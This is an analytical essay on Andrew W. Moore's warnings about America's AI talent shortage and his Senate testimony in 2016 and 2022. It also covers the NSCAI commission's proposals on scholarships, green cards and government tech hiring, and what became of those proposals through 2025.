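# Andrew W. Moore on AI Talent Shortages and US–China Technological Competition

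## The case for training more AI experts, 2015–2018

Andrew W. Moore is a computer scientist who has worked in university research, at Google and as an adviser to the US government. Since the mid-2010s he has argued that the United States trains too few experts in artificial intelligence (AI) and could lose its lead to other countries as a result. On 30 November 2016 he made this argument in testimony to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas. He used "AI expert" that year to mean a computer science graduate with expert-level training in AI, not anyone who used AI tools at work. The "talent war" was his phrase for the international competition among companies, universities and governments to hire these experts. The talent pipeline was the path from school through university and graduate study into AI work.

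Moore received a doctorate from the University of Cambridge in 1991 and joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University, in Pittsburgh, in 1993. According to the university's *Moore Steps Down as Dean of CMU's School of Computer Science*, Google recruited him in 2006 as a vice president to open its Pittsburgh office, and he returned as dean of computer science in August 2014. He left at the end of 2018 to lead Google Cloud AI, the western Pennsylvania news outlet TribLive reported. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a congressional advisory body that issued its final report in 2021, and later became chief executive of Lovelace AI.

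### From rare skills to missing teachers

Moore had raised this concern before the hearing. In *A Powerful Look at the Future of AI*, a TechRepublic interview, Reese (2015) quoted him on an "incredible shortage" of people trained in the mathematics, statistics and computer science behind autonomous systems. Moore said then that what kept him up at night was whether enough middle-school and high-school students would want to enter the field. At the hearing a year later, he told the senators, "What keeps me awake at night is the talent war," according to Route Fifty (2016), a publication for state and local officials.

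In his written statement, Moore (2016) explained that AI experts are rare because they need both a natural ability to deal with logic, mathematics and software on a massive scale and intense training in many disciplines at once, including algorithms, robotics, security, ethics and advanced probability. The breadth of this training fits his description of AI systems as a stack of layers. Computing hardware is at the bottom, followed by software for processing huge datasets, machine learning (programs that find patterns in data), statistical models that predict how a real system such as a farm or a city behaves, and, at the top, software that supports decisions. Each layer builds on those below, so somebody who works at the top presumably has to understand much of what lies underneath.

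Moore called the AI systems of the time "idiot savants" that could only "search the space we prescribe really well," as quoted in The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). Each new application therefore needed an AI expert to prescribe that space.

Moore wrote that a graduate with expert-level AI training adds between $5 million and $10 million to a company's bottom line, which is why companies got into "crazy bidding wars" for young experts.

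The estimate deserves little weight. Moore introduced it as a judgment from his experience at a leading technology company, and he published no method for it. He did not say whether the sum covered one year or a whole career, or whether it described the average expert or the next one a company might hire. Experience at Google may also be a poor guide to other employers. A small improvement to a search engine reaches an enormous number of users, while an expert's work in a hospital or a small factory benefits far fewer people. Experts are also worth more because they are rare, so if the country trained many more of them, as Moore wanted, each additional one would probably add less. Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* gave the range as Moore's estimate of the extra earnings from every AI-trained programmer a tech company hires, but did not mention where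 the estimate came from.

The claim that firms would pay a lot for AI experts is weaker but better supported. According to The Register, Moore told the hearing that companies were offering academics packages of two to three million dollars to leave academia for industry, while some of his own colleagues struggled to find funding for research on better prosthetic hands.

According to Moore, leaving a university was becoming more lucrative for professors, while raising money for research inside one was becoming harder. Yet professors, by his account, trained thousands of AI experts for the country every year. If many of them left and too few graduate students followed them, the supply of experts would dry up. *U.S. Needs To Train More AI Experts To Stave Off Global Competitors* (Spice, 2016), his university's report of the spoken testimony, quoted Moore as worried that the production of young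 experts "will stall, as will innovation."

The shortage of AI experts could therefore perpetuate itself, because scarcity raises pay, high pay draws teachers away, and fewer teachers train fewer experts. There are two separate claims here, one about research and one about teaching.

Moore held that new ideas in AI came primarily from universities, and he credited North American professors and their graduate students with deep learning (the technique behind most of the decade's progress), self-driving and spoken dialogue systems, among other advances. Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, disagreed at the same hearing, saying that "basic research is happening in industry," as Route Fifty reported. Brockman also put the past year's government investment in AI at $1 billion and the technology industry's at $8 billion, according to Engadget. If Brockman was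 right, a professor who moves to a company may well continue to produce research there, and the only certain loss to the country is the professor's teaching.

*AI Faculty Shortages* (2022), by Remco Zwetsloot and Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the best-known challenge to the argument about teaching. Zwetsloot and Corrigan agreed that universities had gaps in their capacity to teach AI, but disputed the usual explanations, that companies were poaching professors and that new PhDs had lost interest in academic careers. If those explanations are wrong, the obvious remaining possibility is that universities create and fill too few posts. That would be a problem of university budgets and hiring, which persuading prominent researchers to turn down industry jobs would not solve.

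Moore's testimony does little to answer this. He gave no count of departures, from Carnegie Mellon or anywhere else. His written statement noted that the Carnegie Mellon faculty in leading positions at Microsoft, IBM, Google, Amazon and Apple were typically on leave, which suggests that they had not left the university permanently. His own school also grew despite the bidding wars, with its incoming undergraduate class rising from 139 in 2014 to 211 in 2018, according to The Piper's *Personal Mention* (2018), a column in the university's community newsletter. The same column announced that Moore was leaving for "a new professional opportunity." He went to Google, an example of the movement he had described to the Senate, though not of its predicted effect.

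The two accounts are partly compatible, because a department can lose the few people best able to supervise doctoral students at the forefront of the field and still have enough lecturers for its undergraduate courses. The Register reported an example of such a loss from that season. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent expert in computer vision who directed AI research at Stanford University, had just left that post for Google's cloud business. Moore may well have been right that companies were hiring people like Li, but he had much less ground for saying that this would cut off the supply of graduates.

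### The remedies, and who would gain from them

For faculty, Moore suggested that Congress consider "star grants," multi-year awards to the top 100 researchers. He said some international competitors already issued them, though he did not name any. For graduate students, he wanted more fellowships in AI-related fields and more multi-year research awards that let professors support a student throughout graduate study. He also wanted the country to remain able to attract the best people from abroad to study, work, do research and start companies.

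Moore also asked for more computer science in schools. He said Congress had made a start with the Every Student Succeeds Act, a federal education law that stressed the subject. He proposed that research universities, community colleges and schools work together more closely on curricula and teacher training. As an example, he cited TEALS, a Microsoft programme whose volunteer computer scientists were helping teachers in Pittsburgh's public schools.

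Existing workers would not need a computer science degree, Moore wrote, but they would need to be able to work with advanced machines and understand data. Most training programmes either moved people into new careers or taught them to run one type of equipment, and he doubted that either model would fit a technology spreading across many industries at once. AI itself might help by following each learner's progress and adapting the course to it. In his spoken testimony, according to Spice, he also proposed retraining technologists who were not up to date on AI and adopting federal research strategies that would encourage professors to move between universities and industry throughout their careers. The NSCAI would return to education and immigration after 2018.

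Moore's own school stood to benefit from his proposals. He ran Carnegie Mellon's school of computer science, which he described as the top-ranked in the country, with well over 100 faculty and 1,000 students in AI-related research and education. Carnegie Mellon would have received some of the star grants for the top 100 researchers, along with fellowships and research awards. Openness to foreign students would have helped it fill its classes. Beyond talent, Moore also asked for federal research on the safety of AI systems, a shared public network of data, and "grand challenges," competitions in which teams of researchers and companies work on a set problem. Universities like his could expect a part in all of these. He also sat on the government affairs committee of the Computing Research Association (CRA), which published one of the fullest accounts of the hearing.

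Still, there is a decent case for public funding, whoever makes it. A company that hires a professor gets the benefit of the professor's work but does not bear most of the loss when the professor stops teaching, because most of the students taught over the next twenty years would have worked for other employers. Similarly, no single company has much incentive to pay for a doctorate when a rival can hire the graduate the day after. Firms therefore tend to underfund training that they all need, and governments pay for a good deal of education for that reason.

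The case is stronger for some of the remedies than for others. Fellowships support the training that turns capable graduates into experts, and they produce results within several years. Immigration can work faster because the experts arrive with much of their training done. Star grants look weaker. Matching the packages that Moore described, at two to three million dollars for each of 100 people, would cost $200 million to $300 million, a large share of the $1 billion that Brockman said the government was investing in a year. Moore also described the grants as research awards, so they would help fund laboratories but do less to close the pay gap. If Zwetsloot and Corrigan are right about teaching capacity, the most useful measure might be funding more teaching posts, which is not on Moore's list. Moore did not estimate what his remedies would cost or how many experts each would yield, so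 a senator had little basis for choosing among them.

### A million students

In his spoken testimony, Moore said the United States should be preparing a million school students to join the AI industry. Reports of the hearing differ on which students he meant. Spice says high school students, while Engadget says middle schoolers. Route Fifty doesn't mention the million figure, but reports that Moore wanted an emphasis on science and mathematics starting in elementary school.

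CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) offers the most likely explanation. It reports Moore's testimony that the country needed to train "a million of the nation's high schoolers." When John Thune, the Republican who chaired the full committee, later asked how to win the talent war, Moore answered that it began in middle school, with more students encouraged to learn mathematics and science. On this reading, the million were high schoolers, and their preparation should start in middle school. Moore similarly told the broadcaster Charlie Rose, in the interview *Conversation with Andrew Moore on Artificial Intelligence*, that future experts needed to have loved mathematics in high school because "math is the center of all of A.I."

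Only Engadget reported Moore's estimate that of a million students, perhaps 1%, or 10,000, would stick with AI. Even if the country ended up with 400 experts at the level of the witnesses, he said, they would still have too much work to do.

Ten thousand experts would equal only a fifth of one year's American computer science graduates, whose number the trade publication CIO Dive put that week at an estimated 50,000. Moore himself wrote in his statement that professors were already producing thousands of AI experts a year, so a single cohort of a million students would add at most a few years' worth of existing production. The effect would be much larger if each new cohort of high schoolers went through the programme, but none of the reports gives the period over which he meant the million to be spread.

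It would also have been slow. A fourteen-year-old who started in the autumn of 2016 could finish a bachelor's degree around 2024 and a doctorate closer to 2030, too late to help much with the bidding war already under way. The 1% was an offhand guess, and nobody at the hearing seems to have asked who would teach the million.

A better defence of the idea is that teaching the other 990,000 students would still be worthwhile, even though they went into other work, if Moore was right that ordinary workers would need some grasp of data and computation. But this is a reason to improve mathematics and computing in schools generally, and it has little to do with a shortage of experts.

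In May 2018 Moore's university, Carnegie Mellon, announced the first undergraduate degree in AI at any American university. The Piper confirms that the university established it under his leadership. "Specialists in artificial intelligence have never been more important, in shorter supply," Moore told Spice (2018), in *Carnegie Mellon Launches Undergraduate Degree in Artificial Intelligence*. Students would get the same grounding in computer science and mathematics as their classmates, with additional courses in statistics and probability, machine learning and related subjects, and a strong emphasis on ethics. Reid Simmons, a professor of robotics and computer science, directed the programme. It had room for about 30 to 35 new students a year, who would enter in their second year. At that rate, it would take roughly 300 such programmes to produce 10,000 graduates a year.

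### Where China came in

Moore hardly mentioned China in his written statement. He wrote of an "international war for talent" and of bidding wars "from Beijing to Boston to Pittsburgh to Paris," naming Beijing as one of four cities where employers were competing for the same people. He also wrote that the United States was "not winning in the rate of production of these young experts." This claim is about skilled people, not the quality of American research or products, and he gave no graduate figures for any country to support it.

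Moore was more specific when he spoke. *Lawmakers mull US role in AI technology* (The Hill, 2016) quotes him as saying "We're so short of experts here," and then that "China and India are pumping out major scientists that can do good work here." CIO Dive repeated the quotation from The Hill, so the two reports are one source. The last "here" is ambiguous. It may mean the field of AI, in which case Moore was describing two competitors, or the United States, in which case he was describing two places from which Americans could recruit. He did put India on the same footing as China, which is not how people usually talk about a strategic rival.

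Sen. Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, made the link between China and national security in his opening remarks, before any witness had spoken. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, prints the remarks in full. Cruz called the United States the preeminent leader in developing AI and warned that this could soon change. He quoted the *Wall Street Journal* on the ambition of Chinese internet companies to compete head-to-head with American ones. He said that ceding leadership to China, Russia and other foreign governments would put the country at a technological disadvantage and could have implications for national security.

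Moore also raised security, mentioning defence and state-sponsored hacking in his written statement. When Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked about immediate policy concerns, Moore replied that the technology was "available to bad guys too," mentioned repressive regimes and face recognition, and said "We need to stay ahead," according to The Hill. In the reported remarks, he named China when discussing scientists but did not name any country when discussing bad guys. Engadget combined the two subjects and described competition from China and India as the "looming fear" of the hearing, but this was the reporter's summary of the mood, not Moore's testimony.

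If the United States was to recruit from China and India, its immigration policy mattered at least as much as its schools. Moore discussed this with the journalist Kara Swisher in August 2018 on *Andrew Moore, dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science*, an episode of the podcast Recode Decode. He said he was "concerned" that anti-immigrant fervour would deter the next generation of great computer scientists from coming to America. Carnegie Mellon had not yet seen any effect on its application numbers.

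## Commission proposals on education, immigration and government hiring, 2018–2021

By the time he spoke to Swisher, Moore had also become an adviser on national security. In March 2018 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, launched a task force on AI and national security, with Moore and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as co-chairs. Its members came from universities, technology companies and defence contractors. In the CNAS announcement (2018), Moore said that AI systems should keep "ultimate decision authority with the human." He did not discuss China or a shortage of experts.

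That June, CNAS (2018) released a primer on AI for policymakers, which Work called the "intellectual vector" for the task force. In a December 2019 report, CNAS (2019) called for new school curricula, better-prepared teachers and openness to foreign talent, which it described as a cornerstone of American innovation. Moore had proposed similar remedies in 2016, but these recommendations are the think tank's. By August 2021, Work's co-chair was Sarah Sewall, according to CNAS (2021).

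Moore's role on the task force drew criticism when Google announced that he would succeed Fei-Fei Li as head of AI at its cloud business. Google employees had protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Work had reportedly helped to create it. A former employee told Business Insider that hiring Moore was a "punch in the face" to the employees who had protested.

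Congress created the 15-seat NSCAI in August 2018. James Mattis, then secretary of defense, nominated Moore, according to the NSCAI's list of members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Work was vice chair.

### Moore's part in the commission

Moore chaired the working group on global leadership in AI research. In June 2019 he met with two other commissioners, Schmidt and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, at the Pentagon. According to NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research Summary of Conclusions* (2020), the three agreed that the American advantage in AI research was at risk sooner than people appreciated. They blamed problems in developing and retaining talent, and said rapid Chinese progress and tight federal research budgets were making matters worse.

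According to figures from that meeting, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, paid for $165 million of proposals in 2018 and turned away another $190 million that its reviewers had rated highly. If so, the country already had capable researchers with good ideas and no money to pursue them. This supports Moore's complaint in 2016 that professors struggled to raise funds. It also suggests that research, at least, was limited more by a lack of grants than by a lack of talent.

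The talent proposals came mostly from a different group, the workforce team. An opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in September 2020 noted that José-Marie Griffiths, president of Dakota State University, chaired the team. At the team's September 2019 meeting, Griffiths, William Mark and Mignon Clyburn planned to turn next to immigration and education. They also agreed that there was a "land rush for AI talent" in which the government was unlikely to compete on pay.

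Moore's commission emails, which became public after a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2020), a civil liberties group, show that in April 2019 he asked the staff for figures on new entrants to the field. He wanted to know how many people each year started an undergraduate degree, a doctorate or a faculty career in computer science, statistics and, if possible, AI, divided by gender and by whether they were American or foreign. Two weeks later the staff sent him an analysis of 14 years of survey data from the Computing Research Association, and he replied, "Excellent data!" His 2016 testimony had lacked such figures. That August he also asked his fellow commissioners to comment on a matrix of research areas that the government should prioritise to keep the country competitive in national security.

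The 756-page *Final Report* of Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) lists Moore among its authors, but its proposals are joint positions of the commissioners. Moore later told a Senate subcommittee that the commission had made "strong recommendations" (*Statement of Dr. Andrew Moore*, 2022), but this general endorsement does not show that he devised the visa or scholarship plans.

### China in the commission's reports

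China was far more prominent in the commission's work than it had been in Moore's testimony. Fortune (2019) counted more than 50 mentions of the country in the commission's interim report of November 2019. The report also called technical talent "the most important driver of progress" (quoted in CNAS, 2023). Yet the commission's leaders declined to say who was ahead by how much. "We tried not to have a scorecard," Work said in FedScoop's *China's lead on some aspects of AI doesn't mean it's ahead 'overall,'* adding that the aim was to win "regardless of who the competitor is."

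By February 2021, Schmidt was more direct, telling senators at a hearing on AI and other technologies that China was "catching up relatively soon, according to their doctrine" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security*, 2021). A Chinese plan to catch up is weak evidence that China will do so. A week later, when the commission approved its final report, Schmidt said the United States was still ahead, and Work warned that the military could lose its technical advantage within a decade.

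Moore spoke about China in his own name at the same meeting. According to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), he called the Chinese government's experiments with surveillance technology Orwellian and praised American companies for their caution over facial recognition. He said the United States had to build technology that preserved Western values while being "prepared for a world in which not everyone is doing that." In his remarks in Defense One, he did not connect this worry about how a government uses AI to his 2016 mention of China as a country that produced many good scientists.

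CSET, the Georgetown centre where Zwetsloot and Corrigan worked, noted that Schmidt and Work put "winning the AI talent competition" first among the pillars of their strategy. In *Technical Talent in Government*, their chapter on government staff, the NSCAI commissioners went further and wrote that the side with the best talent, rather than the best technology, would win. Their reasoning seems to be that algorithms spread quickly, while skilled people are few and can work in only one place at a time. That is plausible for the few experts who build new systems, but less obvious for the much larger group of science and engineering graduates whom most of the proposals would have covered.

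### A second National Defense Education Act

*The Talent Competition*, the part of NSCAI's final report that turned its recommendations into steps for Congress and federal agencies, based its education plan on the National Defense Education Act of 1958. Congress passed the act after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, authorising more than $1 billion for student loans, graduate fellowships and teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. The commissioners noted that the number of college students rose from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970. But baby boomers reached college age in that decade, so enrolment would have grown a good deal without the act.

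The commission proposed a new act under which the NSF would create 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral positions in STEM over five years. Students would get full tuition, room and board, with a yearly stipend of $40,000 for undergraduates and $70,000 for doctoral students. The high graduate stipend was meant to keep Americans from going straight into industry after their first degree. The commission put the total cost at $7.2 billion.

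That figure looks too low. If every recipient held an award for all five years, the undergraduate stipends would cost $5 billion, the doctoral stipends $1.75 billion and the postdoctoral positions about $440 million, based on the commission's estimate of $175,000 per position each year. The total would be $7.2 billion, excluding tuition and housing. Phasing in the awards would leave some money for tuition and housing, but the commission did not set out a schedule for doing so.

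The same act would pay for after-school and summer programmes and for recruiting and training schoolteachers, with no amounts given. The commission also wanted state legislatures to require statistics in middle school and computer science principles in high school, when 47% of high schools offered computer science. The plan contained no money for permanent university teaching posts, the gap that Zwetsloot and Corrigan identified a year later.

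To show the size of the shortage, the commission compared more than 430,000 open computer science jobs in 2020 with 71,000 new graduates a year. The figures came from Code.org, a group that campaigns for more computer science in schools. The comparison is misleading because it sets vacancies at one point in time against graduates over a year, and because employers also fill vacancies with experienced workers and people from other fields. Few of those jobs would have required an AI expert in Moore's sense.

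### Green cards and visas

The commission's boldest proposal was to give a green card (permanent residence) to every foreign student who earned a STEM doctorate at an accredited American university, had a job offer in a related field, and passed a security check. These green cards would not count against the yearly limits. The commission did not estimate how many people would qualify, but it noted that 233,600 foreign graduate students, many of them not doctoral students, were enrolled in science and engineering in 2018.

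It also proposed doubling employment-based green cards from 140,000 to 280,000 a year, with an emphasis on STEM. Fewer than half of these cards went to workers, because family members counted against the same limit. At that rate, the proposal would admit fewer than 70,000 additional workers a year across all occupations.

The commission proposed two new visas for people whom existing categories served badly. One was for entrepreneurs, who had to use visas designed for academics or company employees. The other was for students, researchers and technologists in fields that the NSF judged critical. The NSF would revise its list of these fields every three years. The commission did not specify a yearly number for either visa.

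Several changes needed no new law. Immigration officials could make the O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability," easier to get by giving more weight to achievements in industry, since the existing criteria favoured academics with prizes and publications. They could also admit entrepreneurs under an existing rule and let skilled workers change employers more freely. The commission asked agencies to recover more than 326,000 green cards that had gone unissued because officials were careful not to exceed the limits.

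As with Moore's own remedies, immigration was likely to bring results sooner than scholarships. The commissioners also gave a reason that Moore had not given in 2016, which was to draw talent to the United States and, "just as important, away from competing countries." They hoped that generous admissions might "force China into a dilemma on their domestic front." Schmidt, too, had told the senators that the country needed to keep its foreign-born PhDs.

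### Technical staff for the government

Government agencies faced what the commission called an "alarming talent deficit," the greatest obstacle to making the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies ready for AI by 2025. It thought technical people stayed away less because of low pay than because they expected, often correctly, that the work would be dull and the computers out of date.

The commission's most ambitious remedy was a United States Digital Service Academy, a university for civilians modelled on the five military academies. An independent federal agency would run it with public and private money. During a four-year degree, students would intern at agencies and companies and obtain security clearances, according to Federal News Network. They would then owe five years of civilian service, starting at GS-7, a junior grade on the federal pay scale. The commission's chapter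 on the academy did not give a cost or a number of students. Even if Congress had approved the academy at once, its first class could hardly have graduated by 2025.

The commission proposed a civilian National Reserve Digital Corps, which could have started sooner. Technologists with other jobs would work for the government at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers. MeriTalk reported that they would commit to five years, and Robert Work called them "our reserves." Part-timers could train staff or review a purchase but not run a large system, and the commission accepted that they could not replace permanent employees.

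Each department would have a Digital Corps for those employees, with its own rules for training and promotion, like the Army's Medical Corps. The government would also create formal job categories for software development, data science and AI. Specialists could then spend a whole career on technical work instead of moving into management, the usual route to promotion. This was probably among the cheapest of the proposals.

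### Industry ties and the race with China

Four of the 15 commissioners, including Moore, worked for Google, Microsoft, Oracle or Amazon Web Services, all of which sell technology to the government. When reporters asked about bias, Horvitz said that the commission had consulted civil society groups and academics, and that he had abstained from work on the government's relations with the private sector. Steve Chien, a commissioner from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, said that academia, large technology companies, defence contractors and small businesses all had a role. Chien's answer justifies consulting companies, but it does not justify giving their executives more than a quarter of the votes.

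It is hard to judge how far these ties shaped the talent proposals. Technology companies gain when more skilled workers are available. But the commission also argued that permanent residence would make it easier for workers waiting for green cards to quit or bargain for better wages, which an employer interested only in cheap labour would not have asked for.

The commission added to the suspicion by meeting in private during its first year, and EPIC sued it in September 2019. According to EPIC, a federal judge ruled that December that the commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and in June 2020 that it must open its meetings to the public. In its defence, the commission pointed to five public meetings, more than 2,500 pages of released records and over 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. This was real openness, but much of it came after a court order that the commission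 had fought.

On substance, EPIC objected that the commission had urged the government to adopt AI quickly but had proposed no binding limits on its use. The commissioners answered this sort of criticism by devoting a chapter of the report to democratic values and by recommending audits and risk assessments, which are safeguards but not the legal limits EPIC had asked for.

The description of AI as a race with China also drew objections. Zwetsloot, a critic of the faculty-shortage argument, sided with the commission on this point. Writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, Zwetsloot (2021) argued that technology competition is talent competition and that immigration was America's "key asymmetric talent advantage" over China. An opinion article in The Hill supported "liberal education and immigration policies for illiberal reasons." Fear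 of China might win votes for openness that nothing else had won, but it could also make politicians suspicious of foreign students, particularly those from China. A March 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, which favours restraint in foreign policy, argued that countries should be compared by whether their institutions can turn skilled people into knowledge and products, and that counting who has more talent misses much of the contest.

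### What became of the proposals

The commission closed in October 2021. That month the GAO, the audit agency of Congress, gathered federal technology leaders to discuss what a digital academy might look like. In the defence authorisation act for 2023, Congress created a scholarship programme, the Cyber and Digital Service Academy, instead of the proposed university. Students attend existing colleges and then work for the Defense Department. This is arguably the better design, since it needs no new campus or faculty, but it serves only one department, and the commission had wanted graduates for all of them.

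Bills to create a civilian digital reserve stalled. The closest equivalent came in June 2025, when the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers. Proposals for career tracks made more progress. The federal personnel office created a job category for data scientists in December 2021.

In March 2025, the Trump administration closed 18F, a team of technologists who built software for other agencies. In December, it announced the US Tech Force, which was to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. Like the commission's reserve, the Tech Force lets people work in government without a lifelong commitment. But its members work full time and then leave, so it does little to build the permanent technical staff the commission wanted.

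Congress did not pass the education act in the following years. In 2024 the National Academies' *United States Needs New Strategy to Recruit and Retain STEM Talent* still called for a law modelled on the 1958 law. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on AI education that set up a White House task force and a national student competition, and directed agencies to favour teacher training in AI when awarding grants. The order overlaps with the commission's plans for schools, but only Congress can appropriate the $7.2 billion for scholarships.

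The large immigration proposals failed too. Lawmakers considered lifting green-card limits for STEM graduates in a bill on competition with China, but left that change out of the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022. The National Academies repeated the request for more green cards two years later. Changes that needed no legislation did better for a while. The Biden administration kept the entrepreneur rule in 2021 and issued clearer O-1 guidance for STEM applicants in January 2022.

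Policy on the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, then became more restrictive. On 19 September 2025 Trump signed a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 with each new petition for a worker outside the country. The requirement was initially set to last twelve months. The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and a federal district judge in Washington upheld the fee that December. The commission had considered the H-1B a poor substitute for a green card, but it had wanted to make permanent residence easier to obtain, not to make the temporary visa more expensive. A large company may pay $100,000 for one of the rare experts Moore had described in 2016, but a start-up or university laboratory often cannot.

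The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as excerpted by CNAS (2025), still described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The Quincy Institute's brief pointed out that a country competing by closing itself off would need large new investments to replace the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers that openness had supplied. It found limited evidence of such investment at scale.

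## From more experts to better tools and organization, 2022–2026

Moore testified to the Senate again on 3 May 2022, seven months after the commission closed. He appeared before the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, chaired by Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia. The other witnesses were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, his former fellow commissioner, and Andrew Lohn of CSET. By then Moore ran AI for Google's cloud business. In 2016 he had asked the Senate for more AI experts. This time he talked mostly about tools that people without expert training could use, and about how the Defense Department would have to reorganize to benefit from them.

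### Ahead but losing ground

At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022), Manchin asked the witnesses where the United States ranked in AI and said they did not have to name countries. Moore replied, "We are ahead. We are losing ground." He said he was "most worried about our structures," because automation on a massive scale requires organizations to change how they work.

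Moore did not say who was gaining, or whether he meant research, models, skilled people or government use of AI. His remark about structures suggests he was thinking mainly of government use. In his written statement, which does not mention China, he was more upbeat, writing that the United States "remains the leader in AI." Lohn, not Moore, told Manchin that China had been gaining. C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, reported that the Google and Microsoft witnesses said the United States was ahead of China, Russia and other adversaries, but Moore's answer did not mention China.

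Moore added that companies were good at this kind of organizational change. Manchin took him to mean that the government could contract the work out, and Moore answered, "Perhaps, yes." That answer is hard to reconcile with his opening statement, where he said the armed services needed their own people who could respond to an attack right away.

### Rounds's question about Chinese graduates

Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, asked the question closest to Moore's old subject. He said that, according to an April 2021 *New York Times* article, most AI engineers working in the United States were from China and had studied there. He also said he understood that Chinese universities were graduating AI students at record rates. He asked how American universities could do the same, especially in places like South Dakota.

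None of the witnesses questioned the statistic. If it was right, it reflected immigration at least as much as teaching, since American companies would be relying on people educated in China who chose to move. Moore did not mention immigration. He said there was good news in the "democratization of AI," meaning tools easy enough for people without specialist training to use in their own jobs. He said it was in nobody's interest for these skills to belong only to "this small group of like 100 PhDs each year."

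Moore gave no source for the figure of 100, and in 2016 he had written that professors were training thousands of AI experts a year. He may have been thinking only of the very best doctoral graduates. He also answered a question about engineers by talking largely about users, and easier tools do not remove the need to train the people who build them. Later in the hearing, Lohn said that building a model that generates convincing text takes "many, many geniuses," while using one takes no real programming expertise.

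Better tools may reduce the number of AI experts the United States needs. By 2022, Moore was describing platforms that supplied ready-made versions of the lower layers of the AI stack he had outlined in 2016. A few companies with resources like Google's would build secure "Lego blocks," and "novice engineers" would put them together.

To support this, Moore wrote in his statement that platforms like Google's Vertex AI needed nearly 80% fewer lines of code to train a model. He also wrote that data scientists could build and train models on Vertex AI five times faster than with traditional notebooks, the interactive documents in which they usually write and run code. These figures come from the company that sells Vertex AI, and he did not describe the tests behind them. They also concern data scientists, who already have specialist training, so they are weak evidence of how well a novice would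 do.

Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat and former programmer, asked which jobs in cybersecurity, a field with 600,000 vacancies, were open to people leaving high school or changing careers. Moore recommended learning the programming language Python at a community college and then taking a data science class. He said such a student could get a simple image-recognition system running within hours and would stand out to employers, who would provide further training.

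This advice doesn't contradict Moore's earlier claim that experts are rare, because a student who has taken two courses is not an AI expert in his 2016 sense but part of a much larger group. The advice depends on employers paying for the rest of the training, and they have the same reason not to as they do with doctorates.

### Teams that can act within hours

Moore told the senators that the Defense Department should respond to a major new cyberattack by bringing the right people together within about an hour to build a defence in "ideally less than a day." A week or two later, they would only be double-checking the patches and reviewing what had gone wrong. His "nightmare" was that the government would instead start looking for a contractor. According to his written statement, Google's standard was a patch well within 24 hours and a permanent solution in two weeks.

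He called the idea human-machine teaming, which means organizing work so that people and AI systems each do part of a task. In his example, one set of databases tracks shipping containers, another lists their contents and a third holds analyses of each product's materials. An AI system joins the records and finds that products containing a particular metal alloy are all heading for the same country through different ports. Analysts can then investigate. But the system can find the pattern only if the offices that own the databases agree to share them, and Moore complained that people in the department still had to phone one another for data.

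The department probably could not work at Google's speed. Google runs modern systems that it can update constantly, while Moore told Manchin that many American computer systems had grown up over decades and had serious security holes. Lohn pointed out that organizations are often slow to install an available patch because it might break something. A skilled team with excellent tools could therefore write a fix in an afternoon and wait months for it to take effect. Moore proposed moving to a modern cloud, but that is also a slow project for an organization of that size.

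Moore supported bills to create a cyber reserve to provide extra staff, an idea similar to the commission's digital reserve. He wanted to train its members on the easier tools. He also asked the senators to support the department's new chief digital and AI officer. The department had created the post in late 2021, and Craig Martell, who had led machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft, was about to start the job.

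Moore worried less about money than about whether the new officer would get enough support to change how the Defense Department operated, since "you cannot just magic AI on top of existing systems." Breaking Defense's *Google exec pushes lawmakers to support Pentagon's AI efforts* reported that the department was seeking $273 million in the 2023 budget to demonstrate and validate AI and machine learning, along with smaller sums, and that Moore feared lawmakers' support would be "just lots of talk." The transcript suggests a broader complaint. Rounds had asked him to grade the department, and Moore wanted support from both the government and the centre of the department.

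A strong central office can work well with small teams that act within hours, if it supplies shared data and approved tools in advance. But if the teams need its permission each time, the office becomes another source of delay. Moore did not say how to prevent this.

### From tenfold to ten-thousandfold

Near the end of his written statement, Moore wrote that AI could let 5,000 people do as much as 50,000. He did not say which work he meant, when this would happen or how he arrived at the figures. His most concrete example was a Navy project in which drones photograph ships, Google's software spots rust, and an analyst reviews the results and schedules repairs. He wrote that this had saved the Navy thousands of hours a year in readiness, but he did not say how many inspectors' hours it replaced, so the example can't support his claim of a tenfold gain.

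Manchin connected the figure to China. In his opening remarks he said that China had four times the American population, that the United States could not win a competition in manpower and that automation was therefore its only option. But a tenfold gain would not overcome that disadvantage if China had the same tools, and Horvitz told the subcommittee that technical advances "spread around the world like lightning." The gain would go to whichever country put the tools to use sooner, which is a better argument for Moore's concern with organization than for automation alone.

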